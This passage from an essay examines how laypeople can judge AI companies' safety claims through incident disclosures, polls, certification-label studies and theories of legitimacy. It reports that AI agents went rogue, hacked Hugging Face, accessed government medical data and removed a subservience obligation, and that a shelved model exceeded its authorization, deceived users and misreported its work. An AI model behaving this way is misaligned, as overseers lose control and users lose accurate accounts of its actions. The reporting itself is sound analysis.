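Jackson accepted that AI executives' hyperbole has made their products seem more powerful. He added that many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and that investors had begun to react badly to talk of safety problems. A layperson can check whether an admission also makes the company look good. OpenAI's admission that it missed a hack by its own models for a week is better evidence of candour than an admission that a model is dangerously powerful, which may also make the company look impressive.

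In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework. One of the first six concerned the removal of an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the newest as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

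A layperson can judge how a company handled an incident by how long it took to discover it and how long it then took to tell the people affected or the public. A long delay in discovering an incident suggests poor monitoring, and a long delay in telling people suggests reluctance to disclose. OpenAI's critics have accused it of both. Jackson wrote that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks.

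Some delay in reporting an incident may be reasonable while a company investigates or fixes a security hole. A reader who knows only the dates of the incident and the report cannot tell whether the company was slow to notice the incident or slow to disclose it.

Even an assurance that seems simple can be hard to check. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would disclose more incidents but that none were as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The two incidents that OpenAI rated as critical became public ten days later. This does not prove Altman wrong, because the hack of Hugging Face was already public and may have been more severe. To check his claim, a reader would need to compare the old and new incidents on the same severity scale.

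The number of incidents each developer reports is a poor guide to which one is safest. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them all will have a longer list than one that doesn't look. If the public punishes developers for long lists, others will learn to keep theirs short.

### Decisions that cost something

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it described its work to users. The *Journal* also reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it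 had done.

The decision had a downside for OpenAI. It became public a day before the company's developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He credited OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but expected others to dismiss the announcement as a way to attract interest.

Even a company that cared little about safety might have held the model back for commercial reasons, because customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it probably gave up only a few weeks of sales and some goodwill.

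Some invented numbers show how much these explanations matter. Suppose that in a given year a careful developer has a 20% chance of shelving a model over safety, and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer is then ten times as likely to shelve a model. But a careless developer might also do it for publicity or to avoid selling a poor product. That could raise its chance to 10%, which would make the careful developer only twice as likely to shelve one. The decision is still evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it is far from proof.

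Jackson's main complaint was that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. He thought it negligent to rely on private companies that have "every reason to behave recklessly", even if OpenAI chose well. The shelving makes OpenAI's safety claims somewhat more credible, but it is not evidence that the company's power is legitimate, because a company can use a power well without having a right to it.

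OpenAI had already accepted other delays. After the hack of Hugging Face, it paused training new models for two weeks, increased its monitoring and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. These steps were sensible, but they are weaker evidence of good character than they would have been without the hack, because a careless company would also want to be seen to act after an embarrassment.

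OpenAI announced another pause in August. Axios contrasted it with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. A layperson could not tell from the pause alone whether OpenAI was more cautious than Anthropic or had more to fix. She also could not simply trust Anthropic's assurance, given how long its biological filters had been off.

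### Can insiders disagree?

Employees have seen evidence that the public hasn't. If they can speak freely, some of them would probably object to a false safety claim, so their silence is somewhat reassuring. It is much weaker evidence if they risk their jobs by objecting.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's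 messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public facts fit either account. A company that holds details of security flaws needs rules about who may share them, but it could also use those rules to silence critics. To tell which happened here, an outsider would need to know what the researchers disclosed, what the policies allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Without those records, she has reason for concern but can't conclude that the company punished dissent.

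The dismissals may matter to a layperson whichever side is right. If the remaining staff have become more afraid to speak, she should be less reassured when nobody objects to the next safety claim. She can watch for public criticism by current employees and check whether OpenAI publishes clear rules on what its staff may tell outside evaluators.

A month before the dismissals, OpenAI began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Such a process may help the company find problems, but outsiders cannot easily see what happens to the reports. Brundage suggested paying people who tell the authorities about false safety claims, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud. For example, an employee might know that a developer had deceptively chosen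 which model to show its auditors, which an outsider would struggle to detect.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is evidence that many people close to the technology are worried, although the signatures shouldn't be counted as independent assessments.

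The letter is weaker evidence that employees are free to dissent, because they addressed it to the government and their employers were moving toward the same position. In September, Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Signing a letter that an employer broadly agrees with takes less courage than publicly disputing the company's claim about a particular model.

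Calls for caution can also be good for business. In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and a slowdown may protect whoever is ahead.

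But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, and a company that only wanted an advantage would have less reason to propose that. Whether the danger is real also doesn't depend on whether Anthropic would benefit. A layperson should give a company's warnings less weight when it stands to gain from them, as she does with its reassurances.

### Honest companies can be wrong

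Most of these signs help a reader judge whether a developer is honest, and only indirectly whether its model is safe. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had an 85 per cent chance of getting a favourable report, partly because the developer might hide the danger and partly because its tests might miss it. Suppose a reader becomes certain that the developer hides nothing, but its tests would still miss the danger in 40 per cent of unsafe models. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.12 to about 2.4, so a favourable report now raises her confidence that the model is safe from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. To be more confident, she would need to know that the tests were better than this, which she can't learn from the developer's honesty alone.

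Anthropic may have been sincere in February 2026 when it rated the risk from its models as very low. It did not know that its filters were off. Conversely, an evasive company may have a harmless model.

Incidents are an exception, because they are evidence about the models and the company's control over them, whatever its motive for reporting the incidents. The same incident can also count both for and against a company. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is fairly good evidence that the company will sometimes hold a model back, but also evidence that its training methods can produce a model that deceives its users.

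## How do people in fact judge AI companies' safety claims?

Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI* (2026). It found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and only 8 per cent had "a great deal" or "quite a bit". The share with little or no confidence was also 59 per cent in Pew's August 2024 survey, published in 2025.

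Experts are nearly as distrustful. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for independent certification, notes that in the 2025 report, 55 per cent of AI experts also had little or no confidence in companies. Laypeople's distrust is therefore unlikely to result simply from knowing less.

These answers describe a general attitude, and a person can distrust the industry without having heard any safety claims. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about a specific case. The US government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the survey asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June who they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty per cent of respondents chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have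 an opinion. Among those who picked a side, about two in three picked the government.

The size of the undecided group is encouraging. Only 51 per cent of the sample had heard of Claude, and hardly anyone could have seen the evidence in the dispute. Anderson would have advised most respondents to suspend judgement. But the question made this easy, because the third option let people cite unfamiliarity rather than say that they trusted neither side.

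The same people had much firmer views about rules. Eighty-nine per cent supported making AI companies publish the safety tests of their most powerful systems, 89 per cent supported independent review before release, and 81 per cent would let the federal government block a risky system. People can want outside checks without understanding the technology. But Verasight offered only degrees of support and opposition and mentioned no drawbacks, which made agreeing easy.

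The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll with tougher questions, most of which set a policy against the strongest objection to it. In this online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 65 per cent still preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions about federal oversight. Most Americans evidently want outside checks, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

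Many people also doubt the companies' motives. AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry, and 43 per cent of Verasight's respondents thought these were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Nine per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent were unsure. Such suspicion is sensible, but it applies equally to every developer. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the result to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. A company therefore gains little by spending more on safety.

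### Why the preferred overseer changes with the question

Poll results differ on who should check the companies, partly because the polls offer different choices. The AI Policy Institute offered two, and respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026, offered a longer list. A federal agency like the one that approves medicines came first with only 23 per cent, followed by an industry coalition with 18 per cent and an international board of industry experts with 13. Another 20 per cent were not sure. (Just Capital attributes the 23 per cent to daily AI users, but it appears to be the figure for all adults.) The sample was not random, so these numbers have no calculable margin of error. Even in a perfect sample, the longer list would have divided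 people who might all have preferred a government body to a company.

Polls also differ in which job they ask about. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported a survey from March and April 2025 that asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above". The researchers treated this as having no opinion, but some people may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. Among people who chose another option, more than half wanted a public-private or multinational partnership. Running an AI system is a different job from inspecting it, and someone could sensibly want a company to run it and a regulator to inspect it.

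People often choose more than one overseer when a poll allows it. Gallup found that majorities favoured government regulation, companies working together on shared rules, and testing by independent experts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits, cites polling in which Americans preferred independent experts to both company self-assessment and direct government testing. This doesn't contradict the AI Policy Institute's 62 to 24 result, because independent experts were not one of that poll's two choices.

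Changing the alternative can even reverse a poll's result. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, a temporary ban on more powerful AI beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66 to 21. Support for an identically worded ban on local data centres fell from 57 per cent to 38 when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with them. Many people who chose a ban were probably rejecting the option without rules.

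Asking about the government also brings in party politics. In the same poll, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The gap was much wider in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-sample survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, in which 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That question was about the record of a government led by a Republican president, whereas the first was about a policy. In Pew Research Center's surveys, distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2026, and Democrats are now the more sceptical party (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). Opinion about AI itself is less partisan. The University of Wisconsin–Madison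 (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and did not find AI to be a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

Attitudes to government differ between countries too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys covering more than 30 countries, found that people in Southeast Asia had the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI, while people in North America and Europe were more sceptical. Some governments may deserve more trust than others, and people in some countries may be less willing to criticise theirs to a pollster.

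People may also have different dangers in mind when they say a model is safe. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear, held by 64 per cent. Just Capital asked people who supported a pause in AI development which concern they most wanted companies to address. The top two answers were data privacy and security (21 per cent) and AI causing harm or escaping control (20 per cent). A developer's claim that its model cannot replace a weapons specialist does not address a person's worry about the privacy of her medical records.

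### Do labels help people judge?

Few people will read a system card of more than 200 pages, so several researchers have tested whether a simple label, like the ones on organic food, could show the public that experts have checked an AI system.

In an early study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Survey participants chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, were told that both systems had earned it, and rated their trust again. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

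Participants could easily guess what the researchers expected, because everyone gave ratings first without the label and then with it. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, reduced this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. In their first two experiments, people imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system that screened applicants. A simple label raised trust in the system's competence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale among 128 participants, and by 2.1 points among another 232. In the second group, a version that also listed seven European guidelines for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.6 points.

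Those participants were recruited mainly through social media, and their average age was under 30. The third experiment used 846 people who roughly matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. In this sample, the more detailed label raised trust in competence by only about 0.8 points, which is probably the best of the three estimates for the general public. The effect was about the same for high-stakes and low-stakes systems, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a larger effect for high-stakes systems.

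Participants in the third experiment also rated a second system, which they knew had no label. Those who had seen a label on the other system trusted the unlabelled system's competence about 0.3 points less than those who had not. A label can therefore reduce trust in unlabelled competitors. That is fair if nearly every good system gets a label, but a small company may have a safe product and be unable to afford certification.

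Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 participants how much they trusted hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants labelled with a low, intermediate or high grade for data security and privacy. Trust rose with the grade. Before seeing any labels, participants had trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with the intermediate grade. Without labels, then, they would have trusted an insecure product too much and a very secure one too little. Graded labels can correct both mistakes if the grades are accurate.

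### More trust or better-placed trust?

These experiments show that labels change how much people trust AI systems, but not whether people would notice an undeserved label. Trust is calibrated when it is high where deserved and low where not, and average trust can rise while calibration stays the same or gets worse.

Suppose people rate their trust in a careful developer and a careless one at 49 out of 100 each. If a strict auditor labels only the careful developer, trust in it rises to 58, 9 points above the careless one. If a lax auditor labels both, trust in both rises to 58, and people still trust them equally. A researcher who measured only the change in trust in labelled developers would record the same 9-point success in both cases, even though the lax auditor also raised trust in the careless developer.

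Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only by varying whether the label is deserved. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a panel of experts had verified the labelled system against European criteria. No participant saw a label from an auditor with a poor record, or evidence that contradicted the label. Given what they had read, participants were right to trust the system more. Pfeuffer came closer because she varied the products' stated quality. But participants had only the label to judge by, so she could test whether they understood it but not whether they could catch a false one.

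The case for audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* has the same problem. The paper cites studies from several industries in which audits made organisations' claims more credible to their audiences, but bad audits might have this effect too.

A better experiment would present sound and unsound safety claims and compare how much people trust each. It could also vary facts that a careful reader might use, such as who paid the auditor and whether that auditor had ever failed a client. Few experiments like this exist for AI companies' safety claims. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60 per cent used surveys, and only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. The papers used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, but they hardly mentioned artificial general intelligence, the kind of AI that frontier developers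 say they are building.

Researchers have studied how people judge news more than how they judge AI companies' safety claims. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined dozens of studies in which people rated true and false news, and found that on average they rated the true news as more accurate. Laypeople can therefore tell good claims from bad ones in some conditions. But newspaper readers often know something about the people and events in a story, and they have no such background knowledge of an unpublished test of an AI model.

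### Trusting experts on one's own side

Better information would help less if people accepted it only from experts they already agreed with. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*. They showed 1,500 US adults fictional scientists with excellent credentials, including posts at leading universities and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Each scientist gave a view on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns, and the researchers randomly chose whether he described the risk as high or low.

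Participants were much more likely to call a scientist a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert when his conclusion was the usual one among people who shared their values, even though his credentials were the same whichever conclusion he gave. Kahan calls this tendency "cultural cognition". It is a problem for Anderson's tests because two people who look up the same CV may draw opposite conclusions from it.

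In *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) offered another explanation for Kahan's finding. People in different political groups usually start with different beliefs about the facts, as well as different loyalties. Someone who already has good evidence that smoking is dangerous should think less of a doctor who denies it, even if they feel no loyalty to other non-smokers. Most experiments on motivated reasoning cannot separate the effects of prior beliefs from those of loyalty. Kahan's finding still holds, but it is less clear that the participants were being irrational.

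Kahan and other colleagues had also reported that people who were good with numbers were more biased when reading political data, apparently because they used their skill to defend their side. In *No Association Between Numerical Ability and Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no such pattern. Their result suggests that education need not make political bias worse, though it may not cure it.

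In AI, the evidence of such bias is mixed. For *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight asked people about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. It told a random half of its sample that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who is well known on the left, and the other half that it came from "a Senator". Republican support was 59 per cent without the name and 48 per cent with it. Only about 850 people of all parties saw each version, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The question also measured support for a policy, not trust in an expert.

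On other questions, people did not simply follow their party. Ninety per cent of Democrats and 88 per cent of Republicans supported disclosure of safety tests. In the dispute over Anthropic's models, Republicans preferred the government's judgement to the company's by 38 per cent to 9. Democrats also trusted the government more, even though it was a Republican administration. Opinion could divide along party lines if one party became strongly associated with warnings about AI and the other with dismissing them.

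### Does it help to disclose a conflict of interest?

People can allow for a speaker's bias only if they know about it, so a natural remedy is to make advisers disclose their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly and from a distance, and advisers who could examine the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

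Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were higher on average and less accurate than those of guessers who did not know. The researchers suggested that warning guessers made some advisers feel free to exaggerate, and that others exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount their advice.

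The same three researchers again found that disclosure had harmful effects in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but others have had different results. Ismayilov and Potters found neither harm nor benefit in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could also punish the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one. Whether disclosure helps seems to depend on what else the adviser stands to lose.

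A frontier developer is in a different position from the student advisers. It obviously profits from its models, so a formal disclosure would tell the public little. Unlike the students, it also has a reputation to protect, because it makes claims year after year and a journalist or former employee may expose a false one. The experiment may be more relevant to auditors, whose payments from developers are less obvious.

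It also shows why general suspicion of AI companies is of limited use. The guessers knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much. Most Americans likewise suspect that developers' safety claims are too favourable, but they cannot tell whether a particular company has left out a small problem or a serious one.

### Ability, motivation or information?

People need less technical ability to judge companies and auditors than to judge the evidence itself. In the interviews by Scharowski and colleagues, people who had never worked with AI wanted to know who awarded the label, how the auditors weighed their criteria and whether the auditors had financial ties to the companies. An expert would ask much the same questions. Some interviewees also warned that a label without figures for accuracy could produce "blind trust". However, only 2 of the 12 interviewees found that "fair user interaction",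 one of the label's four categories, meant what they had expected.

Professionals also struggle when the evidence is missing, even when they have money at stake and so a strong motive to judge correctly. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people in venture capital. Of these, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

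Motivated reasoning can distort how people judge experts, and it may come to matter more in AI. But large majorities in both parties currently want the same checks on AI companies, and more than half of the public declined to take sides in a heated dispute about one company's model. Partisan bias cannot be the main reason people struggle to judge safety claims if so many have not yet formed a view.

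The main weakness is therefore probably the information people get. If a careful and a careless developer publish the same assurance, an intelligent and impartial reader has to trust them equally. The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. A direct test would give some people better information, pay others for accurate answers and train a third group, and compare how well each group could tell sound safety claims from unsound ones.

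The label experiments suggest that people will use simple information when they have it and may not question it much. An undeserved label might then raise trust in a developer about as much as a deserved one.

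## What justification do developers owe the public?

The public regarded Enron, Volkswagen and Wells Fargo as upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) uses these cases to separate two senses of legitimacy. A company is descriptively legitimate if people believe it has a right to its power, and normatively legitimate only if it has that right. Surveys can measure descriptive but not normative legitimacy. A developer that claims to be legitimate is asserting normative legitimacy, so it owes the public some reason to think the claim is true. Philosophers disagree about what kind of reason would be enough.

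### Reasons that everyone could accept

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a state could rightly use force on citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality. He assumed that reasonable people propose only rules they would accept themselves, and that they expect other honest and intelligent people to disagree with them. He argued that political power is legitimate only if those who hold it follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. They must be able to defend those essentials with "public reasons", which draw on common sense, uncontroversial science and widely shared values such as equal basic rights. For example, "it would deny some citizens a fair trial" is a public reason, but "my scripture forbids it" is not, because people of other faiths can reasonably reject it.

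Public justification means giving people who are subject to power reasons they could understand and accept. In 2018 Reuben Binns applied the idea to algorithms. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan, and the bank and the applicant disagree about what fairness requires. Binns argued that the bank should have to defend its system with public reasons, and suggested that the same rule might apply to decision-making power in general. If so, a frontier developer could defend a risky release by appealing to the diseases the model might help cure, but not by saying that humanity is destined to create a superior intelligence.

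Stone and Mittelstadt object that this asks too much of public reasons. Rawls meant them for constitutional questions, on which citizens share enough values to reach an answer. Public reasons are much less likely to settle detailed questions such as "acceptable levels of bias and risk". For example, courts that use software to predict reoffending must decide how many harmless people to detain to keep one dangerous person off the streets, and reasonable people will disagree about the number.

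A model might speed up both medical research and weapons development. Nearly everyone wants more cures and fewer pandemics, but these shared values do not determine how a developer should trade one off against the other. Public reasons can rule out some bad justifications for releasing a model, but they will rarely show that a particular risk is acceptable. People who cannot agree on the answer may still agree on who should decide, which is why Stone and Mittelstadt put more hope in democratic authorisation.

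### The publicity requirement

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) also bases the right to govern on democratic authorisation. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people cannot do the same in return. Governing is one way of using power, and consists of settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works.

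He thinks power over others always needs justifying, because it exposes them to wrongful interference, makes them less than equal and leaves them with less control over their shared life. When the stakes are high, people who govern must therefore pursue good ends, use their power in the right way (which he calls procedural legitimacy) and have the right to use it (proper authority). A wise and kind dictator may pursue good ends, but his subjects still have a reason to overthrow him.

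Power is procedurally legitimate if its holders stay within set limits and apply public rules consistently, and if people can replace them and challenge their decisions. Proper authority comes from the governed, who grant it through democratic processes.

Lazar then argues that neither condition can be met in secret. Citizens cannot hold an official to a rule if they cannot know whether he has broken it, and they cannot be his equals if they cannot tell whether he treats them as equals. Authority also needs openness, because authorising someone is like consenting to what they do. Consent means little if people do not know what they are consenting to, and they cannot withdraw it if they do not know it is in force.

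Lazar illustrates this with a town that decides to appoint 100 special constables to penalise littering. A computer picks them at random and notifies each one directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter he did not drop. The town did choose her, but she cannot prove it, and he cannot tell her apart from a stranger who enjoys giving orders. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

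Even if the constable has authority and merely lacks a badge, the passer-by has no good reason to believe her, so her authority is of no practical use. Lazar infers a publicity requirement: citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. To find out, they need to know who made a decision, by what rules and with whose permission. Often only the powerful can tell them, so the powerful owe them an explanation.

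The powerful owe a justification to the whole political community, not just to the person a decision affects. The town's other residents also have a complaint about secret constables, even if none of them has dropped or picked up any litter. This makes the duty less burdensome than it sounds, because the powerful don't have to explain every decision to everyone. They have to be able to explain how they make decisions if the community asks.

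The explanation must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen, who may have to make some effort but need not understand the technology. Lazar gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to demand repayment from people the government thought had been overpaid benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system improperly averaged people's incomes. Anyone can see, without reading the code, why averaging would mislead if someone worked for only half the year.

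By this standard, citizens judging whether a developer's power is legitimate need to know who set the threshold for dangerous capability, who could have stopped the release and whether anyone changed the rules beforehand, but not how to score a test of biological knowledge. Where secrecy is justified, Lazar would let the powerful explain themselves to the public's representatives instead. An army, for instance, should not publish its reasons for an attack, but should give them in a secure setting to the politicians who oversee it. A developer could do the same with hazardous test results. An auditor chosen by the developer could not replace those representatives, because the public did not entrust the auditor with that job.

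A patient would rather have a drug that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar argues that this doesn't show that people generally care about results more than explanations, because medicine is a special case. Researchers can test the drug in trials, and patients usually have good reason to trust a doctor who wants them to recover. No one can run such trials on a developer's claims about catastrophic risk, and the public doesn't have the same reason to trust the developer.

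### Is releasing a model a way of governing?

Lazar's argument applies to companies if they govern, and he thinks many do. Social media platforms enforce copyright law for the state and make their own rules where the state has made none. He counts a chatbot's refusals as governing too. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, makes a similar point about the "constitution" of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. A company that writes such a document alone is asking the public to trust it with political choices. Abiri proposes that citizens draft one for their jurisdiction and that every frontier developer there train its models on it.

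These examples concern rules for users. It is less clear that a developer governs anyone when it releases a model that might help a stranger make a weapon. People who never use the model do not have to follow its rules. The company has power over them because it can greatly affect their prospects, but a business that sells something dangerous does not normally count as a government.

The best reason to demand more from the company is that these people have not agreed to the risk. A customer can accept the terms of service for herself but not for her neighbours. Lazar makes the same point about people who reveal things about others when they share their own data with a platform. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that valid consent also requires enough information and a reasonable alternative. People have no such alternative when the risk is a pandemic, because they cannot opt out of it.

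Lack of consent cannot be the whole argument, because cars also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. But legislatures set speed limits and safety standards for cars, so pedestrians have had some say, through their representatives, in how much danger they face. When a developer writes its own threshold, decides whether its model has crossed it and later revises the threshold, it is deciding how much danger everyone faces, as public bodies do for road safety. That comes close to governing in Lazar's sense, although the rules bind the company and not the public.

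The company can reasonably reply that it is selling a lawful product, and that if the law allows too much risk, legislators and regulators owe the public a justification. Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this reasoning. A firm that hires and fires people under a valid employment law does not have to earn that power, because the law has already legitimated it. It would also be strange to expect every company to hold its own referendum. And the state can intervene, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

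The strength of the reply depends on what legislators have decided. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that a new kind of power needs new legitimation, even if its holder already had other powers. If legislators have considered how much catastrophic risk a developer may take and chosen to leave that to the company, the company can fairly point to their decision. But the absence of a ban is weak evidence of permission if they have never considered the question. Even if one country's legislature made a clear decision, it would not represent people elsewhere, who would face the same pandemic without having had a vote.

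The state also cannot give an explanation that depends on facts only the company has. It is probably fairest for the state to justify the level of risk it allows, and for the developer to account for its own choices: the threshold it set, who approved the release and what they knew at the time. The developer's duty is then weaker than the one Lazar places on those who govern, but it applies whether or not a release counts as governing.

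### The limits of technical transparency

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk doubts that citizens would gain power if developers accounted for their choices by publishing as much technical detail as they safely could. Laypeople cannot interpret the details of a model's architecture and parameters, and those details do not show whether the system is fair or worth having. Laypeople must therefore rely on another powerful group, the AI experts who select and translate the details. Those experts often work for the companies that build such systems, and existing arrangements for accountability seldom cover them. Pamuk grants that citizens may still be better off than under total secrecy, provided that something else holds the experts to account.

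Pamuk's example is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to estimate a child's risk of maltreatment. The county was unusually open, publishing much of its data and methods and commissioning outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about the results. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, while others found that its predictions had racial disparities, which staff had offset by distrusting the tool. Pamuk objects that county officials never defended the trade-offs behind the tool in a public forum that the affected families could reach.

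She thinks officials should justify the whole system instead of explaining the algorithm. They would say what the system is for, why they chose its targets, how well it meets them, and how it affects different groups. Unlike Rawls, she does not require reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Officials may appeal to their own party's values, and citizens may reject the justification and try to remove the officials from office.

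In 2020, the British government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used a formula to predict the grades. Nearly 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A list of the formula's variables would have shown that school size affected grades, but not whether that was justified. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades similar to past years. People understood this explanation and still protested. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both left their posts.

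Pamuk argues that the formula would have passed Lazar's tests, since a minister had authorised it, it followed rules and it did not discriminate illegally. This is a good objection to relying on procedure alone, but it is less damaging to Lazar than it appears, because he separately asks whether power serves good ends and agrees that citizens do not need the technical details. However, his publicity requirement covers only how the powerful decide and by what right, while Pamuk would also make them explain who gains and who loses.

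She writes about governments, which act in the name of citizens who can vote them out. Applying her view to AI developers extends it, because a developer does not act in the public's name and most people cannot dismiss its directors. They could hear a full justification, reject it and change nothing.

The content of Pamuk's proposal is easier to apply to AI. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would explain what vetted customers gain from looser safeguards, how well the remaining safeguards work, and who would suffer if a customer misused the model. Laypeople could publicly debate the gains and the potential harm, but judging how well the safeguards work would still depend on tests that laypeople cannot check. Her proposal would therefore reduce citizens' dependence on experts without ending it.

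### What does "safe enough" mean?

When a developer says a model is safe enough to release, it makes a factual claim about how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. It also makes a value judgement about how much of that risk people should accept in return for the benefits.

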